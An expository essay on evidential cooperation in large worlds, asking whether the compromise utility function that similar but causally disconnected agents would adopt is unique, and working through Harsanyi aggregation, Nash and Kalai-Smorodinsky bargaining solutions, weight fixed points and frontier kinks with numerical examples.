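# Is the compromise utility function unique? How it depends on the bargaining solution, the reference class and the disagreement point

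## What a compromise utility function is and why agents would adopt one

In decision theory, a compromise utility function is a weighted sum of several parties' utility functions that all the parties agree to maximise. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party likes better, and the weights determine how much each party's numbers count. The idea matters most for agents that cannot communicate or sign contracts but reason so similarly that each can expect the others to decide as it does. Such agents may all do better by pursuing one shared objective than by each pursuing its own. Writers on this subject have used bargaining theory, the economic theory of how parties divide the gains from an agreement, to work out what the shared objective would be. It is much less clear whether every such agent would arrive at the same objective.

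### Superrationality

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so on the textbook analysis both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose the players are two programs with identical source code, the case that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses to introduce the subject. Neither program can affect the other, but if they run on the same inputs, they must give the same output. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one program cooperates, so the programs get either 2 each or 1 each. A program that treats its own output as evidence about the other's will therefore cooperate.

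Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should cooperate with its twin. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act causes. Cooperating doesn't affect the twin's choice, so the agent should defect. Under evidential decision theory, the agent considers how well things would go on the assumption that it performs the act, so it should cooperate. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) cites a survey of professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has decided what to put in two boxes based on a forecast of what the agent will take. About 30% endorsed the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. Oesterheld thinks the arguments against causal decision theory are much stronger than those for it, but for a convinced causal decision theorist, most of what follows is hypothetical.

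Douglas Hofstadter gave the name superrationality to the cooperative style of reasoning in which agents choose on the assumption that sufficiently similar reasoners will choose the same way. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter 1985), a column first published in June 1983, imagines an oil trillionaire writing to twenty leading rational thinkers. Oesterheld adapts a related game of Hofstadter's. Each of twenty people sends in either a C, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or a D, which adds $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all send C and $5 if all send D. A lone defector gets $43, so each player is tempted to send D. But the players know that they think alike about such puzzles, and Hofstadter's point was that they work out the answer, as a schoolchild works out 507 divided by 13. If good reasoning leads one of them to C, it leads the others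 there too.

Oesterheld rejects the idea that a player called Dennis could reason his way to "everyone cooperates except Dennis". Dennis's grounds for exempting himself are self-serving, and every other player has grounds of the same kind, so if he adopts this rule, he should expect another player, Dana, to exempt herself.

The argument weakens when an agent has better evidence about the others than its own choice provides. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker who has predicted players' replies almost perfectly in the past tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice of C then gives almost no further evidence about what the others will do. Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth are usually in this position because they already know a good deal about each other, which is the reason for considering agents beyond Earth.

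### Agents with different values, far away

If the universe is very large, as many cosmological theories imply, it probably contains many agents too distant for any signal to ever pass between them and us. Some of them will think about decisions much as we do. There is no obvious link between how agents reason and what they value, so some of these similar reasoners will want quite different things. Some will also care about what happens in places they can never reach. Together, these assumptions create a prisoner's dilemma on an enormous scale. Superrational cooperation in this setting is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It was previously called multiverse-wide superrationality, according to the *Overview* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the work on it.

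Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can produce 1 unit of value by its own standards, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an agent devoted to art faces the same diminishing returns in a world full of misery that it could easily relieve. If the two agents reason alike, both do better when each helps the other's cause.

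Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice, and each can produce either *b* units for itself or *c* units for each of *k* agents drawn at random from the group. If all look after themselves, each gets *b*. If all *n* help, each agent has a *k/n* chance of benefiting from any given helper, so it expects *n* × (*k/n*) × *c* = *kc*. Helping is better whenever *kc* exceeds *b*. Each agent gives its own values no priority in that comparison, even though it started out caring about nothing else.

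Perfect correlation is an idealisation. Oesterheld replies that weak correlation suffices when there are many agents. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by ten million. This argument works only if the correlation extends to agents with *different* values, and DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

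The calculation also relied on everyone facing the same choice. Take that away and it stops being obvious what cooperating means. Oesterheld's example has three correlated players who own cake and can post pieces to each other but cannot talk:

| Player | Owns | Values strawberry : vanilla | Utility if all keep their cake | Utility after one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 : 2 | 3 | 5 |
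| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 : 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 : 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the exchange behind the last column, player 1 ends up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. This leaves everybody better off, but so do infinitely many other divisions, and knowing that the others think alike isn't enough to choose between them. For example, if player 1 posts a strawberry cake to player 2, player 1 still can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return.

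In principle, each agent could work out what the others would probably do given each act open to it, but nobody knows how to do this for asymmetric cases. Oesterheld therefore has the agent ask what adopting a particular *objective* is evidence for, which is more tractable than asking the same about a particular act. If its adopting a compromise utility function means that the others adopt the same one, it can find the joint plan that scores highest on that function and carry out its own part.

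Agents have reason to adopt the same compromise utility function, rather than each keeping its own values and giving some weight to the others', because partial weight leaves gains unclaimed. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions each count the other's utility at 80% of their own, and each must choose once between 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Each scores giving at 8.8 and keeping at 10, so both keep and get 10, when both could have had 11. They would then have reason to compromise again, and Oesterheld argues that this continues until they share the same objective. Oesterheld did not have a general proof, but Treutlein later supplied one for a broad class of cases. The same mathematics links the weights in the compromise utility function to the outcome chosen.

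A shared objective is easiest to follow when each party's utility is a sum of contributions from different places, because each agent can then do its part without knowing what the others are doing. Some values don't add up this way. An agent who wants the Riemann hypothesis settled at least once, somewhere, gains nothing from a second proof, for example. Oesterheld's clearest case is a variant of Hofstadter's letter in which twenty people may reply and, if exactly five do, those five get a billion dollars each. Maximising total winnings requires exactly five replies but doesn't determine who should send them. The best strategy for identical reasoners is to reply with probability 1/4 each, which gives about a 20% chance that anyone is paid.

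### ECL and acausal trade

People often confuse ECL with acausal trade. In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact reach a deal by modelling each other, for instance by examining or simulating each other's source code. Each agent does something for the other if it finds that the other does something in return. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) treats this as typically a different mechanism from ECL, which relies on direct correlation. An agent doing ECL learns from its own cooperation that similar agents are more likely to cooperate, and it need not simulate anyone. Treutlein thinks that humans might manage ECL, but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

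Treutlein nevertheless sees no principled distinction between them. If you are my exact copy, I can infer your act directly from mine. With a similar but non-identical agent in a similar but non-identical situation, I have to work out what its reasoning would produce given what mine produces, while it tries to work out the same about me. I then can't treat my beliefs about its response as fixed before I choose, because they may depend on how I commit to respond to it. One commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post raises the same difficulty in a different way. If two agents are alike except that one has started reasoning about ECL, that difference may break the correlation that agent was relying on. I find it hard to see how a clean boundary could hold, at least outside the case of exact copies.

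### Utilities, and the bargaining problem

The numbers in a utility function represent preferences, including preferences between gambles, and many sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Multiply a utility function by any positive number, or add any constant to it, and the agent makes exactly the same choices as before. Its zero and its scale are therefore arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. For one agent this is harmless. For a sum across agents the scale matters a great deal:

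- Outcome X gives the two parties utilities (3, 1) and outcome Y gives (1, 2). The sums are 4 and 3, so X wins.
- Write the second party's utilities in units a tenth the size. X is now (3, 10) and Y is (1, 20). The sums are 13 and 21, so Y wins.

Rescaling one party's utility function doesn't change that party's preferences, but it can change how the options rank by total utility. "Add up everyone's utility" is therefore incomplete without a common scale, and choosing that scale amounts to choosing the weights. Changing the zero point of a party's utility function adds the same amount to every option's total, so the ranking stays the same.

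Bargaining theory starts from the possible outcomes. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either agent's goals. Every unit spent on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns that apply separately to each agent's spending, so when one agent spends *r* on them, Bob gets √(2*r*) units of utility. Each way of dividing the resources can be plotted as a point on a graph, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis.

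These points fill the feasible set, which is all the combinations of utilities that the parties can jointly bring about. Its upper right edge, a curve falling from about (0, 7.63) to (15, 0), is the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain without the other losing. If each spends everything on their own goals, they end up at (10, 3.16), inside the curve. Treutlein takes this as the disagreement point, the utilities the parties are assumed to get if there is no compromise. Compared with that point, at least one party gains and neither loses on the part of the frontier between (12.5, 3.16), where Alice gets all the gains, and (10, 4.47), where Bob does.

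A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible outcome. The best known is the Nash solution. Writing *x*ᵢ for what party *i* gets and *d*ᵢ for what it gets at the disagreement point, it selects the outcome, among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point, with the largest product of gains:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

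For Alice and Bob, this means each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. The result is roughly (11.31, 3.84), with gains of 1.31 and 0.68 and a product of about 0.89. The product is about 0.60 at the frontier point (12, 3.46) and zero at either end of the stretch. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his utilities doesn't change the outcome either, because the constant cancels when the disagreement point is subtracted. If the feasible set is convex (any mixture of two feasible points is also feasible) and includes its boundary, and if everyone can gain at once, exactly one outcome maximises the product.

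### Why a bargaining model, when nobody bargains

Agents in causally disconnected places can't exchange offers or have negotiations that break down. Treutlein acknowledges this but still gives three reasons for using a bargaining model.

The agents have to settle on some compromise, whether or not anyone describes the choice as bargaining. Oesterheld's approach was to put the utility functions on a common scale, with equal variance as a promising way to do so, and then add them. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than it would have been with no compromise, and such a party has no reason to take part. Bargaining theory at least makes the division of gains explicit.

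Treutlein also suggests that a bargaining solution could serve as a focal point (or Schelling point), an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If a few plausible axioms lead to one solution, an agent who finds them has some reason to think that similar agents will find them too. This bears directly on whether the compromise utility function is unique, but Treutlein offers it as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a result in game theory.

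The remaining reason is that the line between ECL and acausal trade is blurred. In ECL, an agent forms beliefs about what others do given what it does itself. If this already involves mutual adjustment, it raises much the same questions as a negotiation, and a theory of negotiation may help answer them.

One drawback of modelling compromise as a bargaining problem is that a single refusal sends everyone to the disagreement point, while real agents might compromise in smaller groups. It is also unclear what the disagreement point should represent, since there is no actual negotiation that could fail.

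The question of uniqueness therefore has two parts. The first is whether a given bargaining solution, set of parties and disagreement point determine exactly one compromise utility function, apart from an overall change of zero and scale. The second is whether anything fixes those three inputs, so that agents who cannot communicate would all start from the same ones. If one agent counted a party that another left out, each could compute a unique function, but the two functions could differ.

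## How a bargaining outcome fixes the weights

If the agents agree on the parties, the feasible set, the disagreement point and the bargaining solution, they can compute an outcome, such as (11.31, 3.84) for Alice and Bob. But agents who can't communicate must turn that outcome into an objective that each can pursue alone. Two theorems show why this objective should be a weighted sum, with all agents using the same weights, and a short calculation gives the weights.

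### Why the objective is a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from a unanimity condition. In the version Treutlein uses, the compromise utility function must rank gambles by expected utility, as each party's own utility function does, and must rank one option at least as high as another whenever every party does. Any function that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions with no negative weights, up to a change of zero and scale.

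To see why, suppose all the parties are indifferent between two options. The compromise utility function must then give both options the same value, so its value for an option can depend only on the parties' utilities. Now suppose there are two parties, and outcome P gives them utilities (4, 0), Q gives (0, 4) and R gives (2, 2). A fair coin toss between P and Q gives each party an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. The compromise value of the toss is the average of the values for P and Q, so R must have that value too. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the compromise function must be linear in the parties' utilities, apart from a constant, which makes it a weighted sum of them plus that constant. The weights needn't be negative, because making one party better off without affecting the others can't lower the compromise value.

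This is also why the Nash product can't serve as the compromise utility function. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product of gains is 0 at P, 0 at Q and 4 at R. An agent that maximised the expected product would value the coin toss at 0 and strictly prefer R to it, although neither party does. After using the product to select an outcome, the parties still need a weighted sum that this outcome maximises.

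Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Nor does it rule out Alice using one set of weights and Bob another.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Treutlein's own theorem closes the second gap for additively separable utilities, meaning those that add up across agents. The joint outcome is Pareto optimal if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum with positive weights, but not if two agents use different weights and the boundary of what each agent can contribute is smooth.

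Alice and Bob waste resources when they use different weights. Let *t* be Bob's weight relative to Alice's. Since *r* units spent on Bob's goals give him √(2*r*), the next small amount gives him 1/√(2*r*) per unit and takes 1 per unit from Alice. An agent using weight *t* therefore stops when √(2*r*) = *t*, having spent *t*²/2. If Alice uses a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 3, she spends 0.5 on his goals and he spends 4.5, which gives (10, 4). If they both use a weight of 2, each spends 2 and they get (11, 4), so Alice gains one unit and Bob loses nothing.

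Shared weights suffice for a Pareto-optimal outcome. The weighted sum adds up the agents' separate contributions, so if each agent maximises their own part, together they maximise the whole. If somebody could still gain without anybody losing, the sum could still rise, so it would not be at its maximum.

The other half starts from a Pareto optimal outcome. Some set of weights makes it the best feasible outcome, and by the same separability, each agent's contribution must be the best that agent could make under those weights. At a smooth point of a boundary, only one set of weights, up to scale, makes that point best, so the weights each agent actually used must match the common ones. *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (Aumann, 1983) relies on the same geometry. When boundaries are smooth, two efficient points add up to an efficient point only if the tangent lines or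 planes at those points are parallel.

### Parties with different beliefs

Everyone in Harsanyi's argument accepted the same odds for the coin toss. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails if the preferences being combined rest on subjective probabilities.

Two parties disagree about whether an instrument will read high or low. Party 1 is 90% sure of high, and party 2 is 90% sure of low. After the reading, a machine acting for both can give either party something worth 1 to it, or split the benefit so that each gets 0.6. With equal weights the machine splits every time, and each party expects 0.6. Both would rather have the machine favour party 1 after a high reading and party 2 after a low one, because each then expects 0.9 by its own probabilities. No fixed weights lead to this policy, because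 the machine favours a party outright only if that party has at least 60% of the total weight, and the two parties can't both have that.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) models two players building a machine together and gives a general proof that a fixed weighted sum is not always compatible with Pareto optimality when the players' beliefs differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) addresses this by multiplying each party's initial weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the machine has since observed. After a high reading, equal weights become 0.9 to 0.1 in party 1's favour, and after a low reading they become 0.1 to 0.9, which produces the policy both parties wanted. Parties that predict well therefore gain influence. If the parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's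 formula.

So if agents have different prior beliefs, the compromise may not be a fixed utility function. Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming that all agents start from a common prior and make a single commitment that they won't revise as they learn more. Agents who reason the same way about decisions might well share a prior, but they don't have to, and Treutlein leaves the case of different priors to future work. The calculations below assume that the parties assign the same probabilities.

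### The weights for the Nash solution

At the Nash outcome, no small move along the Pareto frontier raises the product of gains. If party *i*'s utility changes by a small amount, the product changes by a proportion equal to that amount divided by party *i*'s gain. So for any small move along a smooth frontier, these proportional changes must cancel out:

Δ*x*₁/(*x*₁ − *d*₁) + … + Δ*x*ₙ/(*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ) = 0

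If a weighted sum is to be highest at the same outcome, its changes must cancel out for the same moves. That happens when party *i*'s weight is proportional to

1/(*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

Each party's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its gain. Each gain is measured on that party's own scale, so a larger weight for whoever gains least does not by itself imply favouritism. Rescaling Bob's utilities changes his weight by the inverse factor, so his term in the sum stays the same. The formula thus supplies the common scale that simply adding up everyone's utility lacks.

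For Alice and Bob, a shared weight of *t* means that each spends *t*²/2 on Bob's goals. The outcome is *x* = 15 − *t*² for Alice and *y* = 2*t* for Bob, at least until Bob has spent all his resources on himself, which doesn't happen in the range that matters here. With the disagreement point at (10, √10), Bob's weight should equal Alice's gain divided by his own:

*t* = (5 − *t*²)/(2*t* − √10)

This rearranges to 3*t*² − √10 *t* − 5 = 0, whose positive root is about 1.92. The compromise utility function is Alice's utility plus 1.92 times Bob's, and maximising it gives the Nash outcome, (11.31, 3.84).

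Without a bargaining solution, the parties could disagree over any weight from about 1.58 to 2.24, since every weight in that range leads to a Pareto optimal outcome that leaves neither party below the disagreement point. Equal weights on these scales would give (14, 2), which is worse for Bob than no compromise. For each of several starting weights, the next table shows the resulting outcome and the new weight that the formula gives from the gains.

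| Bob's weight | Outcome (Alice, Bob) | Gains (Alice, Bob) | Weight the formula gives back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | (12.44, 3.20) | (2.44, 0.04) | 64.7 |
| 1.80 | (11.76, 3.60) | (1.76, 0.44) | 4.02 |
| 1.90 | (11.39, 3.80) | (1.39, 0.64) | 2.18 |
| 1.92 | (11.31, 3.84) | (1.31, 0.68) | 1.92 |
| 2.00 | (11.00, 4.00) | (1.00, 0.84) | 1.19 |
| 2.20 | (10.16, 4.40) | (0.16, 1.24) | 0.13 |

When Bob's weight is 1.92, the formula returns 1.92, so this weight is a fixed point. It is the only one, because raising Bob's weight increases his gain and reduces Alice's, which lowers the weight in the last column.

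### Why there is exactly one fixed point

The same result holds for any number of parties if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and everyone can gain at once. The product of gains is continuous, so it has a maximum on such a set. Two different outcomes can't both reach that maximum, because the outcome halfway between them would have a larger product. For example, gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, while the halfway point, (2.5, 2.5), has a product of 6.25. The Nash outcome is therefore unique, but it remains to show that it is also the only outcome whose weights lead back to it.

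Take any outcome *x* at which everyone gains, and give each party a weight of 1/(*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ). Each party's weighted gain is then exactly 1, and the total for *n* parties is *n*. Suppose that no feasible outcome has a higher weighted sum. Then for any other feasible outcome *y* that leaves nobody below the disagreement point,

(*y*₁ − *d*₁)/(*x*₁ − *d*₁) + … + (*y*ₙ − *d*ₙ)/(*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ) ≤ *n*.

The *n* ratios on the left average at most 1. When non-negative numbers average at most 1, their product is at most 1, so the product of gains at *y* is no larger than at *x*. Any outcome that is best under its own weights is therefore the Nash outcome.

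Conversely, suppose that some feasible *y* had a higher weighted sum than the Nash outcome under the weights computed at that outcome. By convexity, the parties could move a small part of the way from the Nash outcome towards *y*. For a small enough move, the proportional change in the product of gains is almost exactly the change in the weighted sum, so the product would rise. This is impossible because the Nash outcome already maximises the product. So the Nash outcome has the highest weighted sum under its own weights, and a fixed point always exists.

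### Reaching it by adjustment

An agent who didn't know this proof might try to find the weights by guessing one, working out the outcome, computing a new weight from the gains, and repeating. This fails for Alice and Bob. Starting from 1.92, just under the exact value of 1.9215, the successive weights are about 1.938, 1.741 and 6.18. At 6.18 both agents spend everything on Bob's goals, and Alice gets nothing. Near the fixed point, each round multiplies the error by about −11, so the weight alternates between too high and too low and gets further away each time. Both gains are small, so a modest shift in the outcome changes them by a large proportion.

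The calculation converges when run in reverse. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, studies a procedure that starts with weights and finds the frontier outcome at which all the *weighted* gains are equal. The slope of the frontier at that outcome then gives the new weights. For Alice and Bob, starting from equal weights, this gives 2.03, then 1.91, then 1.92. Each round shrinks the error by a factor of about 11 and reverses its sign, because the procedure is the inverse of the one that failed.

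Neither procedure always converges. Matveenko considers frontiers on which a weighted sum of the two gains, each raised to a power *p*, is constant. The procedure converges when *p* is between 1 and 2. Above 2, where the frontier bulges out more sharply, it diverges and the naive procedure converges. At exactly 2, both oscillate forever unless they start at the answer.

These failures don't make the compromise utility function any less unique, and an agent can avoid them by maximising the product of gains directly. Taking smaller steps also helps. In the Alice and Bob case, the naive procedure converges from nearby if each round moves the weight less than about 16% of the way to its new value. But it isn't enough to say that agents would "adjust until their weights are consistent". Two agents could apply the same formula, adjust in different ways, and end up in different places. (Whether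 agents' beliefs about each other's actions could settle the matter is a separate question, for later.)

### Efficiency, equity and coalitions

Lloyd Shapley derived these weights differently. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, reprinted 1988), he acknowledged that most theorists regard comparing one person's utility with another's as an unsound basis for a theory, but he thought such comparisons could still be derived from a solution. He accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient (it maximises the total) and equitable (the parties share the profit equally).

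In a bargaining problem, the Nash outcome is the one that passes this test. With Bob's weight at 1.92, no feasible outcome has a higher weighted total, and the weighted gains are equal, at 1.31 for Alice and 0.68 × 1.92 = 1.31 for Bob. According to Matveenko, Shapley spoke of "efficiency" weights and "equity" weights, and Yaari (*Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*, 1981) later interpreted the two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian. Matveenko also extends the result to parties with unequal bargaining power, where each party's weight in the sum is its gain-equalising weight multiplied by its bargaining power.

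With two parties, the Nash solution lies somewhere between maximising the unweighted sum and equalising the unweighted gains. Rachmilevitch, in a 2023 paper on whether the Nash solution is more utilitarian or more egalitarian, shows that this can fail with three. Suppose three parties share the chances of winning one prize, which is worth 10 to the first, 6 to the second and 1 to the third, and they get nothing if they disagree. Maximising the sum gives the first party the prize outright, so the second gets 0. Equalising expected gains gives everyone about 0.79. The Nash solution gives each party a one-third chance, which is worth 2 to the second party. This is more than the second party gets under either of the other rules, so the Nash outcome, though still unique, does not lie between theirs.

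Uniqueness can fail once smaller groups have options of their own. Shapley wanted a theory that covered what each coalition could achieve by itself, which the bargaining model leaves out. As Aumann describes the method, one picks trial weights and computes the largest weighted total that each coalition could secure. Each party's share is the average amount it adds as the parties join one by one, over every possible order of joining. If the parties can achieve these shares without transferring utility to one another, the outcome is a value of the game. This is again a fixed-point condition on the weights, but now several sets of weights may satisfy it. Aumann's axioms therefore characterise a *set* of values for each game. With two parties, the only value is the Nash outcome.

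There is also more than one such theory. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, compares Shapley's value with an earlier one by Harsanyi. Both agree with the Nash solution for two parties and satisfy axioms that look identical, but Harsanyi's version lists payoffs for every coalition, while Shapley's lists them only for the group as a whole. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, gives examples in which both theories lead to results he considers highly counter-intuitive. Hart later worked out Harsanyi's solution for Roth's examples and some by Wayne Shafer, and reports in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* that the difficulties disappear. So if agents could form smaller compromises among themselves, the instruction to use the Nash weights would be incomplete, because they would also have to choose between rival extensions of the Nash solution.

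### Kinks and flat stretches

Even without coalitions, the link between outcomes and weights is one-to-one only where the frontier curves smoothly. In a two-party example from Aumann, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the feasible outcomes are those with *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 6 and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 8. The frontier's two straight edges meet in a corner at (4, 2), which is the Nash outcome. This point maximizes the weighted sum of utilities for any relative weight on party 2 between 1 and 2.

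An agent using a weight of 1.2 and an agent using 1.8 would act alike in this problem, but they could act differently in another. Suppose one of them discovers a way to give party 2 one more unit while party 1 loses 1.5. The agent would take it with a weight of 1.8 but not with 1.2. Treutlein expects the rule that everyone must use the same weights to hold at kinks only "to some degree", since agents with slightly different weights can still reach a Pareto optimal outcome there.

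The gains are 4 and 2, so the inverse-gain formula gives party 2 a relative weight of 2, which is at the end of the range. At that weight, every outcome on the edge from (0, 4) to (4, 2) has a weighted sum of 8, including (0, 4), where party 1 gains nothing. The formula's weights are unique, but they don't determine the outcome. Aumann rules out such cases by requiring the feasible set for the whole group to be smooth, and notes that his theorems are false without that condition.

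Flat stretches cause a further problem if several agents have to act separately. In an example from Treutlein, each of two agents can contribute any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs with a negative entry. The disagreement point is (0, 0) and the Nash outcome is (1, 1), with equal weights. The agents can reach this outcome if each contributes (0.5, 0.5), or if the first contributes (2, −1) and the second (−1, 2). But if the first contributes (2, −1) expecting (−1, 2) from the second, and the second contributes (0.5, 0.5), the result is (2.5, −0.5). The second agent ends up below its disagreement point, although both agents maximised the correct compromise utility function and aimed at the correct outcome.

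Treutlein proves that in the additively separable case such mismatches are never Pareto inefficient. In the example, the utilities still add up to 2 but are divided wrongly. Without separability, the result could also be inefficient. If the joint feasible set is *strictly* convex, with no flat stretches on its boundary, mismatches can't arise, because each agent has only one contribution that fits the chosen outcome.

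Treutlein also argues, without a formal proof, that these cases should be rare. Two agents' frontiers would need flat stretches with the same slope, and a frontier can have only countably many flat stretches. Even in such a case, one way of splitting the work might still stand out, such as (0.5, 0.5) for both agents in the example.

The argument from rarity works best when the agents' frontiers are unrelated. Agents with similar resources and technology might well exchange one kind of value for another at the same fixed rate, and superrational cooperation is about agents who resemble each other in at least some respects. In the example, the two frontiers are identical. But such symmetry also makes it easiest for both agents to see that the symmetrical split is the obvious one.

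Flat stretches that belong to only one agent are harder to dismiss as rare. In Treutlein's basic model, each agent can randomise over a finite list of actions, so with two parties the frontier consists of straight edges and corners. Suppose the Nash outcome falls partway along an edge and no two agents' edges are parallel. Then exactly one agent has to randomise to reach it, and under the compromise utility function that agent is indifferent between all the points on the edge. It can break the tie by aiming for the Nash outcome, since the other agents' contributions are already fixed. If it remembered only the weights, it could choose an end of the edge where one party is worse off than with no compromise.

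## How the choice of bargaining solution changes the compromise

The calculations so far used the Nash solution, but economists have proposed several alternatives. Two agents who agree on the parties, the feasible set and the disagreement point can still adopt different objectives if they divide the gains by different rules.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share three properties. They never pick an outcome when another would be better for everyone, they treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, and they don't depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utility function. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, calls any solution with these properties "standard". Many solutions are standard, but with two parties, adding one further axiom leaves only the Nash solution, and adding a different one leaves only the Kalai-Smorodinsky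 solution, so no standard solution satisfies both axioms.

### Should options that nobody chooses matter?

Suppose two parties can divide 10 units of utility however they like, and each gets 0 without a deal. Every standard solution gives (5, 5). Now suppose party 2 can no longer get more than 5. This removes only outcomes the parties would not have chosen, so the axiom behind the Nash solution, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires them to stay at (5, 5). The Nash solution always satisfies this axiom, because an outcome with the largest product of gains in one set also has the largest product in any smaller set that contains it.

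But party 2 now gets the most it could possibly get, while party 1 gets only half of its own maximum. Before the change, each had given up half. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution in which these maximums count. One first finds each party's ideal, the most it could get in any feasible outcome. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where every party has covered the same fraction of the distance from its disagreement utility to its ideal. With ideals of 10 and 5, that point is (6.67, 3.33), where each party gets two-thirds of its ideal. Party 2 has lost 1.67 units through the removal of outcomes that neither party would have chosen. (The frontier here is a straight line, so both rules imply equal weights and differ only in the outcome to aim for. On a curved frontier the weights would differ too.)

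Treutlein finds independence appealing and disagrees with the idea of fairness behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Splitting gains equally makes sense when the parties share a currency such as money, but agents with arbitrary utility functions have no such currency. Treutlein also objects to how the solution treats parties with identical values, though this objection is partly about how to count members.

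Independence helps agents who can't communicate, because they don't need to agree about remote possibilities. If every feasible outcome counts, as in Treutlein's definition, Alice's ideal is 15 and Bob's is 7.63, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bob a weight of 2.01. But Alice gets 15 only if Bob gets nothing, and he would never agree to that. If we count only outcomes that leave neither party below the disagreement point, the ideals are 12.5 and 4.47, and Bob's weight is 1.92. So two agents could both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and still choose different weights. Under the Nash solution, counting the unacceptable outcomes doesn't change the weights.

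Treutlein cites another route to the Nash solution, due to Terje Lensberg, which replaces independence with a condition about renegotiation. If some parties keep what the solution gives them and the others bargain again over the rest, the others should end up where they started. Suppose three parties divide 12 units, and party 3 can use at most 6:

- The Nash solution gives each party 4. If party 1 keeps its 4, the other two divide the remaining 8 equally, and nothing changes.
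- The Kalai-Smorodinsky ideals are 12, 12 and 6, so the shares are 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4. If party 1 keeps its 4.8, the other two have 7.2 to divide and ideals of 7.2 and 6. Party 3's share rises from 2.4 to 3.27.

An agent that uses the Nash solution can therefore work on one part of a large compromise while holding the rest fixed. With the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent's answer may depend on how it divides up the problem.

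### Should anyone lose when the options improve?

Two bargaining problems illustrate Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection to the Nash solution. Both have the disagreement point (0, 0). In the first, the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), and every standard solution gives (0.75, 0.75). In the second, the frontier is a single line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). The second feasible set contains the first, so whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can get at least as much as in the first problem, and usually more.

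The Nash solution nevertheless moves to (1, 0.7), which has a product of 0.70, so party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.70 although its opportunities have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.77, 0.77), where both parties are better off than before. It satisfies an axiom called individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other parties' ideals stay the same.

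The weights in the second problem also differ. At the Nash outcome, the inverse-gain formula gives party 2 a weight of 1.43 relative to party 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome lies partway along the line, so party 2's relative weight must be exactly 3.33, and at that weight all the outcomes on the line tie.

A defender of the Nash solution can reply that it hasn't violated its own axiom, because (1, 0.7) wasn't available in the first problem. The two problems differ in how much party 2 loses by helping party 1. In the first problem, moving beyond (0.75, 0.75) in party 1's favour means that party 2 loses three units for every unit party 1 gains. In the second, party 2 loses only 0.3. Starting from (0.77, 0.77), party 2 can give up 9% of its gain and raise party 1's gain by 30%. If party 2 can help that much by giving up so little, it isn't obviously wrong to ask it to help more.

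Monotonicity matters more if the parties can influence what is feasible, because a party that expects to lose from a new opportunity has a reason not to develop it. This is a serious defect if the parties recompute their compromise whenever their options change. It matters less under Treutlein's assumption that agents commit once and don't revise the compromise, since the feasible set would already include the opportunities they could develop.

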